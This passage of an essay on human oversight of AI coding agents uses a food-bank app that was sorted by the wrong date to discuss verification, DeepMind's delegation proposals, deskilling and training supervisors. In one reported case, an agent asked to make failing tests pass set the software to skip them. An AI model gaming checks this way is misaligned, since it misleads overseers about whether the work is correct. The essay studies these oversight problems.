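No proof about delivery dates would reveal that the requirement should have been about use-by dates.

Tests and proofs can still do a lot of the evaluation. Amira doesn't have to trace the code by hand to check that it sorts correctly, and the tests will catch many of the mistakes that later changes introduce. She still has to decide whether the requirement is what the food bank wants and whether the tests cover the cases that matter, and she has to make sure the agent hasn't tampered with them. A Reddit user in Mittal's collection asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent set the software to skip them. Those tests may have been good, whereas Amira's agent passed tests that checked the wrong thing.

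Amira could have caught the problem by writing one test based on the app's purpose, such as checking that yoghurt expiring tomorrow appears above beans expiring in two years. To think of that test, she needed to know how food banks lose food and to realise that "oldest" was ambiguous, but she didn't need to be good at programming.

If she had written the program herself, she would have had to choose which date to sort by, and might have noticed the ambiguity then, though she might also have chosen the delivery date without thinking. People who delegate the work may not see such choices unless the agent asks about them.

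### What to settle before the agent starts

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for delegating to agents, though they have not tested them. They want the specification to cover each party's role, the limits on resources, how often the agent reports and how someone will verify the result.

Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", people should delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should keep dividing it until each part can be checked with an available method, such as a test or a proof. Amira's app would divide into a database, a sorting function and a display, and each part would pass its check. But that wouldn't show that the whole app does what the food bank needs.

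Criteria drift is another difficulty, because people often can't write the full contract until they have seen some output. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, need several rounds of feedback in which a person says what they value. Mittal and colleagues suggest letting users preview the whole process in a "dry run". If a preview had included the words "sort by delivery date", Amira could have objected.

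Tomašev and colleagues also want the amount of checking to depend on the task. An agent might draft an email without interruption but need approval to send it, because sending can't be undone. Asking for approval too often leads to alarm fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. The researchers would therefore require people to justify a decision or step in only when the system is very uncertain or encounters something unexpected. This works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty, and EDPS warns that automated systems often can't reliably assess their own limits. Amira's instruction probably wouldn't have triggered a warning, because "oldest" is an ordinary word.

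When agents pass work to other agents, it can become unclear who is accountable for the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. They don't explain how software could be liable, so the liability would presumably fall on a company.

They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control but takes the blame. A student who must sign a declaration of responsibility for code she can't understand is in a similar position.

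### Does delegation weaken the ability to oversee?

Tomašev and colleagues worry that people who delegate work will lose the ability to judge it. The full argument has four premises:

1. Overseers need to be able to tell good work from bad.
2. People develop and maintain this ability largely by doing the work themselves.
3. People who delegate work do less of it.
4. Nothing else makes up for the practice they lose.

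If all four are true, people who delegate will be worse overseers than they could have been.

There is reasonable evidence that overseers need to know the subject. The primary pupils who judged a robot's mathematics answers were better at spotting mistakes in questions they could solve. But expertise doesn't guarantee good oversight. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell, even among the experienced ones.

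The best evidence here that people learn to judge work by doing it is the debugging gap that Shen and Tamkin found, but it comes from a single session. People who delegate do less of the work almost by definition, though this may apply to only some parts of it. Amira, for example, wrote no code, but she could have spent the time she saved talking to the volunteers.

The premise that nothing makes up for lost practice has the least support. Tomašev and colleagues base their warning on Bainbridge's work on industrial automation and add no new data. Bara (2026) proposes *HAIF*, a framework for teams that work with AI, and points out that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet checking its output takes those same skills. Bara also asserts that experienced staff gradually get worse at catching AI errors as they practise less, but has not tested this in the field.

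Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI would otherwise do, so that they keep their skills. That might be enough for experts, but students who are still learning those skills would need far more practice.

Bainbridge also described a problem that practice can't solve, in a passage that EDPS quotes. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly. She can only judge whether the results are acceptable, because she can't do the job well enough to check the machine's work by redoing it.

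### Can people learn to supervise directly?

If people can't check an agent by redoing its work, perhaps schools should teach supervision as a separate skill. A conductor can lead an orchestra without being able to play every instrument. One of Mittal's users described telling the agent not to write any code until they had agreed on the scope, then limiting how long it could work and how many attempts it could make. Such habits support this view because they take experience with agents more than skill at programming.

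Sterz and colleagues cite experimental research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors during training become better at identifying those errors later, but they also report that the benefits of training overseers have been inconsistent. A trainee who has practised on ten kinds of error may learn to recognise those ten, but she has to know what a correct result looks like to recognise an unfamiliar one. Conductors know what a correct performance sounds like partly because they usually spent years learning an instrument.

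Schools can therefore probably teach the general habits of supervision directly, but students will still need to know the subject. None of these studies measured how much of the work students have to do themselves to learn it. For some tasks, it may be very little. If Amira had spent ten minutes at the food bank deciding which items to hand out first, she would probably have discovered which date mattered.
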